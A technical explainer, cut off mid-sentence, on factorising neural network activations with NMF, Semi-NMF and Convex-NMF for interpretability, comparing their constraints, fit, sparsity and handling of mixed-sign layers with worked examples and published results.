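# Non-negative matrix factorisation of neural network activations: NMF, Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF

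## What it means to factorise a network's activations

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of numbers by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. The method was developed to analyse environmental measurements and later spread to images and text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, now apply NMF and two relatives, Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, to a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. One of the smaller tables lists a modest number of recurring patterns, and the other records how much of each pattern every input contains. Researchers hope the patterns will be concepts a person can recognise, such as a rabbit's ear or the days of the week.

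### From inputs to a matrix

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, small units that each take a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and apply a fixed non-linear function to it. The result is a single number, called the neuron's activation. One popular function, ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero, so the activations are never negative. Other functions let some negative values through, and plain NMF cannot be applied to activations that contain them.

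An image network computes the same *d* quantities, called channels, at each position in a grid over the picture. The resulting grid of vectors is a feature map. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a 14 × 14 grid for the vision model DINOv2, which has 768 channels. Each picture therefore contributes 196 rows of 768 numbers, and the 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, contribute more than 250 million rows.

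One can also average over the grid first and keep a single row per picture or crop. This takes less computation but discards location. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) note in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the ICE method factorises the feature maps before averaging, so its concepts have a location in the image, while the CRAFT method factorises after averaging, so its concepts have none.

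For text, the unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Current language models are mostly transformers, which carry one running vector per token, the residual stream, and let every layer add to it. In the account of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a layer takes the stream *h* and adds two things in turn (leaving out normalisation):

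$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP, or feed-forward block, treats each token separately, and Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write it as

$$a = \sigma(W_K h'), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_V\,a = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

Here σ is the non-linear function, the entries of *a* are the activations of the MLP neurons, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the vector that neuron *i* adds to the residual stream when it is active. A researcher can record *a*, which gives a table of tokens by neurons, or the residual stream, which gives a table of tokens by stream dimensions.

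Either way, the result is an activation matrix *A* with *n* rows, one per input position, and *d* columns. The factorisation does not use the order of the rows, so which image patches were neighbours, or which token followed another, affects the result only to the extent that the activations encode it.

### Why directions rather than neurons

Each column of *A* holds one neuron's activations, and a column is easiest to interpret when its neuron responds to a single concept. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its value. Early work found neurons of this kind, but many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. The activation of such a neuron gives little information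 about which of its concepts is present.

The usual remedy is to look at combinations of neurons, described by directions. A direction is a list of *d* weights, one per neuron, and an input contains a lot of that direction when it activates the neurons in roughly those proportions. Two neurons that each take part in several concepts can still single out one of them when they are active together. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions. The related superposition hypothesis is that a network stores many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. Neurons would then be polysemantic because each would have to contribute to many directions.

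Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to linearity. They also note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so their existence doesn't prove superposition. It seems fairest to treat directions as a working approximation that is often useful. If superposition does hold on a large scale, a factorisation with fewer patterns than the layer has dimensions can recover only a coarse selection of the layer's features.

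The choice of layer also matters more for NMF than for most methods, because NMF requires non-negative entries and rotating the axes can make some entries negative. Inside an MLP, the function σ acts on each neuron separately, so the individual axes are meaningful. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual axes, and one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the computation.

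### One objective, several constraints

Finding the directions is a matter of choosing two matrices. The dictionary *D* has *k* rows, and each row, called an atom, is one direction in activation space. The codes *Z* have one row per input position and one column per atom. Together they should give back the activations as nearly as possible:

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A - ZD\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the double bars with the subscript *F* stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Read row by row, this asks that every activation vector be close to a weighted sum of atoms, with the weights in the matching row of *Z*. The user picks *k*.

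Without constraints, the problem has infinitely many solutions, because one can mix the atoms and undo the mixing in the codes. Constraints narrow the set of solutions and give each atom its meaning. Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that several concept-extraction methods, developed separately, solve this problem under different constraints. The 2025 work on archetypal autoencoders starts from the same list of methods.

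| Method | Codes *Z* | Dictionary *D* | What an atom is |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | a single 1 in each row, otherwise 0 | free | the centre of a cluster of inputs |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | free | atoms of length 1, at right angles (*DD*ᵀ = *I*) | a direction in which the data vary most |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries | a pattern that can only be added |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | output of a small trained network, few non-zeros | free, usually atoms of length 1 | a direction that few inputs use at a time |

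K-means assigns each row of *A* to one of *k* groups and represents it by the group's average. It can't represent a picture as containing both a dog and a ball unless that combination has its own cluster. PCA reconstructs *A* better than any other method with the same *k*, but it finds directions of variation. Fel and colleagues point out that if every picture in a set of dogs shows a dog's head, the head contributes no variance, so PCA may miss it. NMF lets a row use several atoms, unlike K-means, but doesn't let atoms cancel each other, as PCA does. Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF keep the non-negative codes and change the condition on the dictionary.

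The sparse autoencoder fits the table a little less neatly than the others because it computes the codes of each input in a single pass through a trained encoder, rather than solving for them. The encoder is typically one linear map followed by a simple non-linear function. The difference from NMF is smaller than it sounds because, as Fel and colleagues remark, one optimisation step of NMF is much like a linear map followed by ReLU, so many steps resemble a deeper encoder.

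An atom is only a candidate concept until someone has tested it, because the objective has no term for concepts or for how the network later uses its activations. An atom can help to reconstruct *A* even if later layers don't use it, or if it is an average that doesn't correspond to any concept.

### R² and sparsity, worked by hand

Two numbers recur in every comparison of these methods. R² measures how well the reconstruction fits:

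$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert A - ZD\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A - \bar A\rVert_F^2},$$

where every row of *Ā* is the average row of *A*. A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average every time. Sparsity measures how few entries of a matrix are non-zero. Take three input positions, three neurons and two atoms:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0\\0&0&3\\3&5&3\end{pmatrix},\quad Z=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\4&3\end{pmatrix},\quad D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad ZD=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\0&0&3\\4&4&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

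The first atom stands for "neurons 1 and 2 together", the second for "neuron 3 alone", and the third input contains both. The reconstruction is off by 1 in four entries, so the squared error is 4. Each column of *A* averages 2, and the squared deviations from that average sum to 6 + 9 + 11 = 26 over the three rows. Hence R² = 1 − 4/26, or about 0.85. Four of the six codes and three of the six dictionary entries are non-zero.

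K-means with two clusters does worse on the same data. The best clustering merges the first two inputs, leaving a squared error of 9.5 and an R² of 0.63, with three non-zero codes. PCA reaches an R² of exactly 1 if it subtracts the column averages first, because three points always lie in a plane. Its codes then sum to zero down each column, so some must be negative, and a negative amount of a pattern is harder to interpret as a concept.

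The same ordering appears in real networks. Fel and colleagues applied the three methods to the last layer before the output of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. For ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 with PCA, 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with K-means. The share of codes equal to zero was 0 with PCA, 0.44 with NMF and 0.95 with K-means. NMF was therefore only slightly less accurate than PCA, and its codes were fairly sparse. The gain in sparsity depends on the model, since the share of zeros was well above 0.6 on the other two networks.

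The word "sparsity" has different meanings in these papers. The 2023 paper defines it in the text as the proportion of *non-zero* codes, but then tabulates the proportion of zeros. Other work reports the number of non-zero entries, called the ℓ₀ norm. Authors also differ on whether the codes or the dictionary should be sparse. Shafran and colleagues make the dictionary sparse by keeping only the largest entries of each atom, so that every atom involves a small group of neurons.

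### Where the constraint came from

Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, proposed the non-negative model for environmental data, where negative quantities often make no physical sense. They weighted each error by the measurement's known uncertainty. They criticised ordinary factor analysis because often no rotation of its results removes all the negative entries.

Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made NMF famous in 1999 with the stronger claim that non-negativity yields a parts-based representation. They factorised 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels, into 49 atoms. The K-means atoms were whole faces, and the PCA atoms looked like distorted whole faces. The NMF atoms were mouths, noses and other facial features, in several versions and positions. They argued that PCA builds a face by adding and subtracting atoms, so a single atom need not look like anything,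 whereas NMF can only add them, which suits the way parts make up a whole.

Lee and Seung also factorised word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles. The word "lead" came out strongly in one atom beside "metal" and "copper", and in another beside "person", "rules" and "law". A word with two meanings is much like a polysemantic neuron, and the factorisation separated the meanings of "lead" by the words that appeared with it. The faces, however, were frontal views that Lee and Seung had aligned by hand, and they warned that success there did not mean the method would find parts in any collection of images. How far the claim that it finds parts holds for activations is a separate question, but the claim has been influential, and Shafran and colleagues give it as their reason for choosing a non-negative method for language models. *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Lee and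 Seung, 2000) analysed two simple algorithms, one of which minimises the squared error above.

All of this required data without negative entries. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008), a draft of a paper that appeared in 2010, removed that condition. It started from K-means, which already works on data of either sign because its cluster centres may contain negative numbers, though its codes are only zeros and ones. Semi-NMF lets the codes take any non-negative value, which generally gives a tighter fit. Convex-NMF also requires each atom to be a weighted average of actual data points.

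### Letters in the main papers

The form *A* ≈ *ZD*, with one input position per row, matches the 2025 paper by Fel and colleagues, except for a stray transpose in their statement of the objective. Several other papers put inputs in columns. Transposing their *X* ≈ *FG*ᵀ gives *X*ᵀ ≈ *GF*ᵀ, so *G* corresponds to *Z* and *F*ᵀ to *D*. The letters most likely to confuse readers are *Z*, which Shafran and colleagues use for the dictionary, and *A*, which Barez and colleagues use for the codes. In Convex-NMF, *W* holds the weights that combine data points into atoms (*D* = *WA*), while elsewhere *W* is often the dictionary.

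| Work | Factorisation | Inputs are | Dictionary | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, 2025 | *A* ≈ *ZD* | rows | *D* | *Z* |
| Fel and colleagues, 2023 | *A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ | rows | *V* | *U* |
| Paatero and Tapper | *X* = *GF* + *E* | rows | *F* | *G* |
| Lee and Seung, 1999 | *V* ≈ *WH* | columns | *W* | *H* |
| Ding and colleagues | *X* ≈ *FG*ᵀ | columns | *F* | *G* |
| Shafran and colleagues | *A* ≈ *ZY* | columns | *Z* | *Y* |
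| Barez and colleagues | *H* ≈ *WA* | columns | *W* | *A* |

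## Choosing between NMF, Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF

All three methods write *A* ≈ *ZD* with non-negative codes. They differ in the dictionaries they allow:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{NMF:}\quad & A \ge 0,\; Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0\\
\text{Semi-NMF:}\quad & Z \ge 0,\; \text{any } D\\
\text{Convex-NMF:}\quad & Z \ge 0,\; D = WA,\; W \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The weight matrix *W* has one row per atom and one column per input position, so it is the transpose of the *W* in the paper by Ding and colleagues.

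Each row of *ZD* is a sum of non-negative multiples of the atoms, so it lies in the cone that the atoms span. With two atoms, this cone is the wedge between them. Fitting the model places *k* atoms so that their cone comes as close as possible to every row of *A*. In NMF, the atoms can't have negative coordinates. In Semi-NMF, they can go anywhere, so their cone can be much wider than the one the data spans. In Convex-NMF, they are mixtures of data rows, so their cone can't be wider than the data's.

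For example, suppose one neuron responds to ears and another to eyes, and every picture activates them in a ratio between 2:1 and 1:2. NMF can return the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), which separate the ear from the eye, or it can return (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both pairs reconstruct the data exactly, so non-negativity doesn't determine a unique answer even in this simple case. Convex-NMF can't return the first pair, because every average of these pictures' activations has both neurons active. Semi-NMF can return either pair, or (3, −1) and (−1, 3), which also reconstruct the data exactly.

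A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, but the Convex-NMF algorithm of Ding and colleagues only keeps *W* non-negative. Dividing each row of *W* by its sum and multiplying the matching column of *Z* by the same number makes each atom a true weighted average, so it lies in the convex hull of the data. The product *ZWA* stays the same. Krinsman (2022), in *Tensor Algebra and its Applications to Data Science and Statistics*, includes the sum-to-one condition in the definition, which removes the free choice of scale.

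The codes can still have any sum, so a reconstructed row can lie outside the hull, though never outside the cone. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes archetypal analysis, an older related method, as representing the data themselves as convex combinations of a few extreme points, so its codes must also sum to one.

### Negative entries in an atom

Shafran and colleagues chose Semi-NMF for language models because MLP activations often take both signs. In their account, an atom with entries *D<sub>ji</sub>* adds Σ<sub>i</sub> *D<sub>ji</sub>v<sub>i</sub>* to the residual stream, where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the output vector of neuron *i*, so a negative entry subtracts that neuron's output vector.

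A negative entry in an atom can mean that the concept pushes the neuron below zero. It can also be a correction, when another atom present in the same input contributes too much activation to the neuron and this one subtracts some of it. The negative entries in the toy case's atoms, (3, −1) and (−1, 3), are corrections, since neither neuron is ever negative. Lee and Seung criticised PCA for allowing this kind of cancellation, and Semi-NMF allows it too. To tell the two meanings apart, one can check the neuron's recorded activations on inputs where the atom has a large code.

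An atom's effect on the output depends on the neurons' output vectors as well as the signs in *D*, so a negative entry does not by itself mean that the atom suppresses a concept. A neuron with a positive activation can also make a word less likely if its output vector points away from that word. When Shafran and colleagues amplified a group of neurons specific to Wednesday in GPT-2 Large, the model's score for "Wednesday" rose by 2.5 and the scores for the other six days fell by 2.7 to 4.3.

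### How well each method can fit

Allowing more solutions can never raise the lowest attainable error, and the solutions of these methods are nested. If *A* has no negative entries, neither has *WA*, so every Convex-NMF solution is also an NMF solution. Every NMF solution is a Semi-NMF solution. Every Semi-NMF solution is a factorisation with *k* atoms and no sign constraints, and the best of those comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which amounts to PCA without subtracting the column averages first. Writing *E* for the lowest error with *k* atoms,

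$$
\begin{aligned}
A \ge 0:\quad & E_{\text{SVD}} \le E_{\text{Semi}} \le E_{\text{NMF}} \le E_{\text{Convex}}\\
\text{mixed signs:}\quad & E_{\text{SVD}} \le E_{\text{Semi}} \le E_{\text{Convex}}
\end{aligned}
$$

These inequalities hold for the best solutions. The usual algorithms only reach a local minimum, so a given pair of runs can violate them.

The gap between the SVD and Semi-NMF turns out to be tiny. That is surprising, since the SVD uses codes of both signs, and the obvious way to get rid of the negative ones is to split each direction into itself and its opposite, which doubles the number of atoms. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, need only one extra atom. Take *k* − 1 atoms from the SVD and add one more, equal to minus their sum. The *k* atoms now sum to zero, so adding the same constant to all *k* codes of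 a row leaves its reconstruction unchanged, and a large enough constant makes every code non-negative. Hence

$$E_{\text{SVD}}(k) \;\le\; E_{\text{Semi}}(k) \;\le\; E_{\text{SVD}}(k-1).$$

With a hundred atoms, the two ends are usually very close, and often Semi-NMF matches the SVD exactly. Gillis and Kumar prove that it does if all the non-zero rows of the SVD's approximation lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. This holds, for example, if each of those rows has a positive inner product with the average row.

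Non-negative data nearly always pass this test, so Gillis and Kumar question whether Semi-NMF of such data makes sense, given that a simple transformation of the SVD already solves the problem. For a ReLU layer, that seems a good reason to use NMF instead. For a layer with mixed signs, where NMF isn't available, a high R² from Semi-NMF shows that the layer is well approximated in *k* dimensions, but not that it works by adding up patterns. The construction above reaches almost the same R² with atoms that are just PCA-like directions and one leftover. If Semi-NMF atoms are easier to interpret than those of the SVD, the reason must be something other than the quality of the fit, presumably the initialisation or added sparsity regularisation.

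### Seven inputs and five neurons

Ding and colleagues compare the methods on a made-up matrix with seven data points of five values each, which one can think of as seven inputs and five neurons. They use two atoms. K-means puts inputs 1 to 3 in one cluster and inputs 4 to 7 in the other. These are the codes, with the amount of the first atom before the amount of the second:

| Input | SVD | Semi-NMF | Convex-NMF |
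|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.61, 0.12 | 0.31, 0 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.31, 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.22, 0.43 | 0.54, 0.11 | 0.29, 0 |
| 4 | −0.45, 0.30 | 0.77, 1.03 | 0.02, 0.31 |
| 5 | −0.44, −0.12 | 0.14, 0.60 | 0, 0.27 |
| 6 | −0.46, 0.01 | 0.36, 0.77 | 0, 0.30 |
| 7 | −0.52, 0.31 | 0.84, 1.16 | 0.02, 0.36 |

Ding and colleagues note that in both new methods the larger code in each row indicates the K-means cluster, and that Convex-NMF does so more sharply. This difference matters a lot to anyone who interprets an atom by looking at the inputs that contain most of it. For the first Semi-NMF atom, those are inputs 2, 7 and 4, but 7 and 4 belong to the other cluster. For the first Convex-NMF atom, they are inputs 1, 2 and 3, which all belong to the atom's own cluster.

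The atoms explain why. Ding and colleagues scaled them all to length one:

| Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First K-means centre | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.46 | −0.41 |
| First Convex-NMF atom | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.49 | −0.41 |
| First Semi-NMF atom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.51 |
| Second K-means centre | 0.52 | −0.32 | −0.60 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
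| Second Convex-NMF atom | 0.53 | −0.30 | −0.57 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Second Semi-NMF atom | 0.27 | −0.40 | −0.72 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

The two Semi-NMF atoms point in nearly opposite directions, about 151 degrees apart, while the two Convex-NMF atoms are 103 degrees apart. When an input has large coefficients on both Semi-NMF atoms, as input 7 does, the atoms therefore mostly cancel each other on neurons 2, 3 and 5.

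Taken as a pair, the Convex-NMF atoms lie at a distance of 0.08 from the K-means centres, and the Semi-NMF atoms at 0.53. The Semi-NMF atoms still have cosine similarities of about 0.95 and 0.91 with the centres, so the distance of 0.53 somewhat overstates the difference. Both algorithms start from the K-means solution, which must account for part of the agreement, but only Semi-NMF moved far from it. Similarly, on four random two-dimensional datasets with three clusters each, the Convex-NMF atoms almost always lay inside the clusters, while the Semi-NMF atoms tended to lie well outside them.

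Ding and colleagues report errors of 0.27940 for the SVD, 0.27944 for Semi-NMF and 0.30877 for Convex-NMF. These can't be plain values of ‖*A* − *ZD*‖, as labelled, because no approximation of the printed matrix with two atoms has an error below about 9.1. Dividing 9.1 by the matrix's norm, 34.35, gives 0.265, so the reported figures must be relative errors.

The three figures still don't reproduce exactly, and the printed matrix seems to contain four misplaced decimal points. The published K-means centres and SVD atoms come out correctly if one changes 4.7 to 0.47 (input 3, neuron 4), 2.7 to 0.27 (input 4, neuron 5), −8.5 to −0.85 (input 5, neuron 2) and 7.5 to 0.75 (input 5, neuron 4). With these changes, the SVD's relative error is about 0.35, which doesn't match the published figure either. It seems safest to use the three figures only to rank the methods.

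The ranking agrees with the theory. The SVD codes in the table spread over about 132 degrees, less than a half-turn, so the test of Gillis and Kumar applies and the best Semi-NMF has the same error as the SVD. The difference of 0.00004 remains because the algorithm stopped before reaching that optimum. Convex-NMF's extra constraint raises the error by about 10%.

### The link to K-means

Ding and colleagues reached Semi-NMF by loosening the codes of K-means, and they also go in the other direction. Suppose the columns of *Z* must have length one and be at right angles to each other, so that *Z*ᵀ*Z* = *I*. Two non-negative columns can be at right angles only if they are never both non-zero in the same row, so each input can contain at most one atom. The best dictionary for such codes is *D* = *Z*ᵀ*A*, and the squared error becomes

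$$\lVert A - ZD\rVert_F^2 = \lVert A\rVert_F^2 - \operatorname{tr}\!\left(Z^{\top}AA^{\top}Z\right),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. K-means minimises the same expression, with the further requirement that all the non-zero entries in a column of *Z* be equal. Without that requirement, a long vector and a short one in the same direction fit the same atom equally well.

With orthogonal codes, the dictionary *Z*ᵀ*A* satisfies the constraints of NMF, Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF. It is a non-negative mixture of data rows, with *W* = *Z*ᵀ, and it has no negative entries if *A* has none. The three methods are therefore the same in this case, and the choice between them matters only because real inputs contain several atoms at once.

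The data enter the formula only through *AA*ᵀ, the table of inner products between inputs. *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2008; manuscript dated 2005) had already shown that approximating a table of similarities by *ZZ*ᵀ is equivalent to kernel K-means, a version of K-means that needs only the similarities between points, not their coordinates. Convex-NMF also needs only similarities, so it can use another measure of similarity in place of the inner product. Semi-NMF and NMF are harder to adapt because they need the coordinates of the atoms.

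The softer codes help when clusters aren't round. Ding and colleagues placed 200 points in two parallel rods, each of length 1 and diameter 0.1, with their axes 0.3 apart. K-means clustered them poorly, and NMF did well. Directions in activation space are probably more like rods than balls, since a concept can be present weakly or strongly.

### Why Convex-NMF leaves many codes at zero

In the example above, four of the fourteen Convex-NMF codes are zero and none of the Semi-NMF codes are. Ding and colleagues argue that this is typical, and that both *Z* and *W* come out sparse without any penalty. They rewrite the Convex-NMF error as

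$$\lVert A - ZWA\rVert_F^2 = \sum_m \sigma_m^2\,\lVert (I - ZW)\,u_m\rVert^2 ,$$

where the σ<sub>m</sub> are the singular values of *A*, which measure how much of the data lies along each of its main directions, and the *u<sub>m</sub>* are the matching unit vectors with one entry per input. If all *n* singular values were equal, the problem would reduce to making *ZW* as close as possible to the identity matrix. Their lemma gives as the solution to pick *k* of the inputs, use them as atoms and ignore the rest, which is as sparse as possible. They conclude that the more slowly the singular values fall, the sparser the factors will be.

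The lemma isn't quite right, because other solutions have the same error. With two inputs and one atom, choosing one of the inputs leaves a squared error of 1, and so does giving both inputs a weight of 1/√2. In general, any division of the inputs into *k* groups achieves the minimum error with suitable weights. Each input still has at most one non-zero code, so the conclusion holds for *Z*, but *W* can be fairly dense. The lemma also doesn't directly apply to real activations, which have far more rows than columns. At most *d* of their *n* singular values can be non-zero, so the singular values are never all equal.

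A second argument counts parameters. Semi-NMF has *kn* codes and *kd* dictionary entries, while Convex-NMF has *kn* codes and *kn* weights. With more inputs than neurons, Convex-NMF has more parameters even though it is a special case of Semi-NMF, and Ding and colleagues infer that some of them must be zero. This doesn't follow. Many different sets of weights give the same atoms when *n* exceeds *d*, so the extra parameters may just be redundant. (A sparse *W* does always exist, because any point in the cone of the data is a non-negative mixture of at most *d* data rows. Nothing in the objective makes an algorithm find it.)

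The geometry of cones perhaps explains the codes better. If a data row lies outside the cone of the atoms, its best approximation is on the cone's surface, where at least one atom has a code of zero. Convex-NMF atoms are averages of the data, so they tend to lie inside the data cloud and leave many rows outside their cone. Semi-NMF can move its atoms outwards until the cone encloses nearly every row, and rows in the cone's interior have a positive code for every atom. On this view, Convex-NMF has both its higher error and its zeros because many rows lie outside its cone.

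### Results on seven datasets

Ding and colleagues tested the methods on five sets of word counts from documents and computer logs, and on two mixed-sign datasets, Ionosphere and Wave. They matched clusters to known classes in the most favourable way, counted how often the two agreed, and averaged over ten runs. When computing the share of non-zero codes, they treated an entry as zero if it was less than a thousandth of its column's average. The overlap in the last column, which they call the deviation from orthogonality, is the average cosine similarity between pairs of columns of *Z*. It is 0 if no input contains two atoms.

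| Dataset (classes) | K-means accuracy | NMF accuracy | Semi-NMF accuracy | Convex-NMF accuracy | Non-zero codes, Semi / Convex | Overlap, Semi / Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters (10) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.20 |
| URCS (4) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.19 |
| WebKB4 (4) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.11 |
| Log (9) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.48 |
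| WebAce (20) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.95 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.51 |
| Ionosphere (2) | 0.42 | – | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.82 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.16 |
| Wave (2) | 0.50 | – | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.97 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.28 |

Every factorisation beat K-means on every dataset, and NMF was the most accurate on four of the five datasets it applies to. Semi-NMF was slightly more accurate than Convex-NMF on all seven.

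The Ionosphere accuracies deserve little weight. With two classes and the most favourable matching of clusters to classes, accuracy can't fall below 0.5, yet the reported figure for K-means is 0.42. The paper also gives two different Semi-NMF accuracies on this data, 0.59 and 0.729. More generally, accuracy is a poor guide for activations, because each document here has a single correct class, whereas an image patch or a token usually contains several concepts.

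The columns on the codes are more informative, and their differences are too large to be explained by a misprint. With Semi-NMF, between 82% and nearly 100% of the codes are non-zero, so almost every input contains some of almost every atom. Convex-NMF sets between a third and a half of the codes to zero, but an input that contains fifty of a hundred atoms still has far more than the handful of concepts a person would list for it. Ding and colleagues don't report these figures for NMF, but they note that later experiments had found its factors were not necessarily sparse, and that it doesn't always recover parts.

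### Which constraint for which layer

If the activations have no negative entries, NMF is the natural choice. It never fits them better than the best Semi-NMF does, but its atoms cannot cancel each other, so a large code means that the reconstruction contains a large amount of that atom's pattern. NMF is also the only one of the three methods that can both isolate a part that never occurs alone and rule out cancellation.

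NMF can't be used directly on activations with mixed signs, and Ding and colleagues got poor results when they added a constant to make all the values non-negative. Semi-NMF fits such activations nearly as well as possible, but its atoms can cancel each other and its codes are dense, so users of the method have generally added a remedy. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies Semi-NMF to models that take both images and text, and penalises the sum of the codes on the assumption that any one sample contains few concepts. Such a penalty works only if the length of the atoms is limited, since otherwise one could shrink the codes by lengthening the atoms. Shafran and colleagues make the atoms sparse instead, which doesn't by itself reduce the number of atoms per input.

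Convex-NMF works with activations of either sign and gives up some accuracy for atoms that can be traced back to the data. The largest weights in a row of *W* show which inputs an atom mainly averages, which helps when explaining what a direction represents. The atoms of a sparse autoencoder can normally lie anywhere in activation space, and in 2025 Fel and colleagues applied the same restriction to them to make the dictionaries more stable.

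An atom that averages very many inputs, however, ends up near the mean of all the data, and *Ablating Archetypes* warns that atoms near the mean will look stable by cosine distance regardless of what the method has learned. The warning is about autoencoders, but the geometry is the same for Convex-NMF. It would be worth subtracting the mean from the atoms and comparing them again before taking agreement between two runs as a sign of real structure.

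## Preparing the activation matrix

The signs of the entries in *A* determine which of the three methods can be used, and they depend on where in the network the activations come from.

### Which layers contain negative values

Because ReLU outputs are non-negative, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) could apply NMF directly to the activations of image classifiers in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*. To their knowledge, nobody had done this with a trained network before.

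Most transformers use smoother functions. GELU multiplies *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and SiLU multiplies it by 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). Both dip slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, with minimums of about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU. Neither has an upper limit.

Shafran and colleagues note that modern language models often add gating, which removes this lower limit. A gated MLP computes

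$$a = \sigma(W_g h') \odot (W_u h'),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The second vector can have any sign and size, and so can the product. GPT-2 has a plain GELU layer, while Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have gated ones.

The residual stream has positive and negative entries whatever the activation function, because every layer adds a weighted sum to it and the weights have both signs. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) rules out NMF for transformers because GELU produces negative activations, and uses Convex-NMF instead. That reason is incomplete, since the residual stream of a ReLU transformer would have negative entries too. NMF does work on a transformer layer whose outputs are non-negative. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the last layer before the classifier in a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to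 classify reviews, and requires that layer's outputs to be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

### Forcing mixed signs to be non-negative

One can also alter the data to make them non-negative, as NMF requires. Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort the structure of the activation space. R Documentation's *Transforming from Mixed-sign to Nonnegative Data*, from the manual of an NMF package, lists four ways to do it. The table shows the results for two opposite inputs, (2, −1) and (−2, 1).

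| Alteration | First input | Second input | Cosine similarity (−1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping negatives to zero | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Taking absolute values | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Adding 2 to every entry | (4, 1) | (0, 3) | 0.24 |
| Adding 10 to every entry | (12, 9) | (8, 11) | 0.96 |
| Splitting into positive and negative parts | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 0 |

Clipping discards every negative value, so inputs that differ only in their negative values become identical. The loss is the share of the sum of squares of *A* that comes from negative entries, which is easy to compute before clipping. This share is probably small in an ungated GELU layer and about half in a residual stream whose values are roughly symmetric around zero. Taking absolute values is worse for most purposes because it makes opposite directions indistinguishable.

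Adding a constant keeps all the information but moves the tip of the cone, which is the point the model reconstructs when all the codes are zero. The tip therefore defines what "no concept present" means. For a ReLU layer, it is the state in which every neuron outputs zero. After adding *c* to every entry, it is the state in which every neuron has the value −*c*, which the network may never come near. The most negative entry in the matrix determines *c*, so one outlier at −10 is enough to turn the third row of the table into the fourth, where two opposite inputs look almost the same.

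Ding and colleagues tested this alteration by adding the smallest constant that made all the entries non-negative. On the Wave data, which has two classes, accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.503 for Semi-NMF and from 0.5738 to 0.5297 for Convex-NMF. K-means had scored 0.5018 on the original data, and guessing would score about 0.5, so Semi-NMF lost nearly all of its advantage. (They ran the test on Ionosphere too, where the reported accuracies are unreliable.)

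The test used the two methods that don't need the shift, so it shows that shifting does harm but doesn't measure how well NMF performs afterwards. If the factorisation had one atom per class, as seems likely, two atoms also had to account for the constant. With a hundred atoms, the constant might take up only one, and the loss would probably be smaller.

Splitting replaces each column by two, one holding its positive values and the other the sizes of its negative values. R Documentation notes that one can reverse the operation exactly if the threshold is zero. (The package stacks the two halves as rows because it keeps variables in rows. With one input per row, they belong side by side.) Writing *A*₊ and *A*₋ for the halves, NMF fits both with the same codes:

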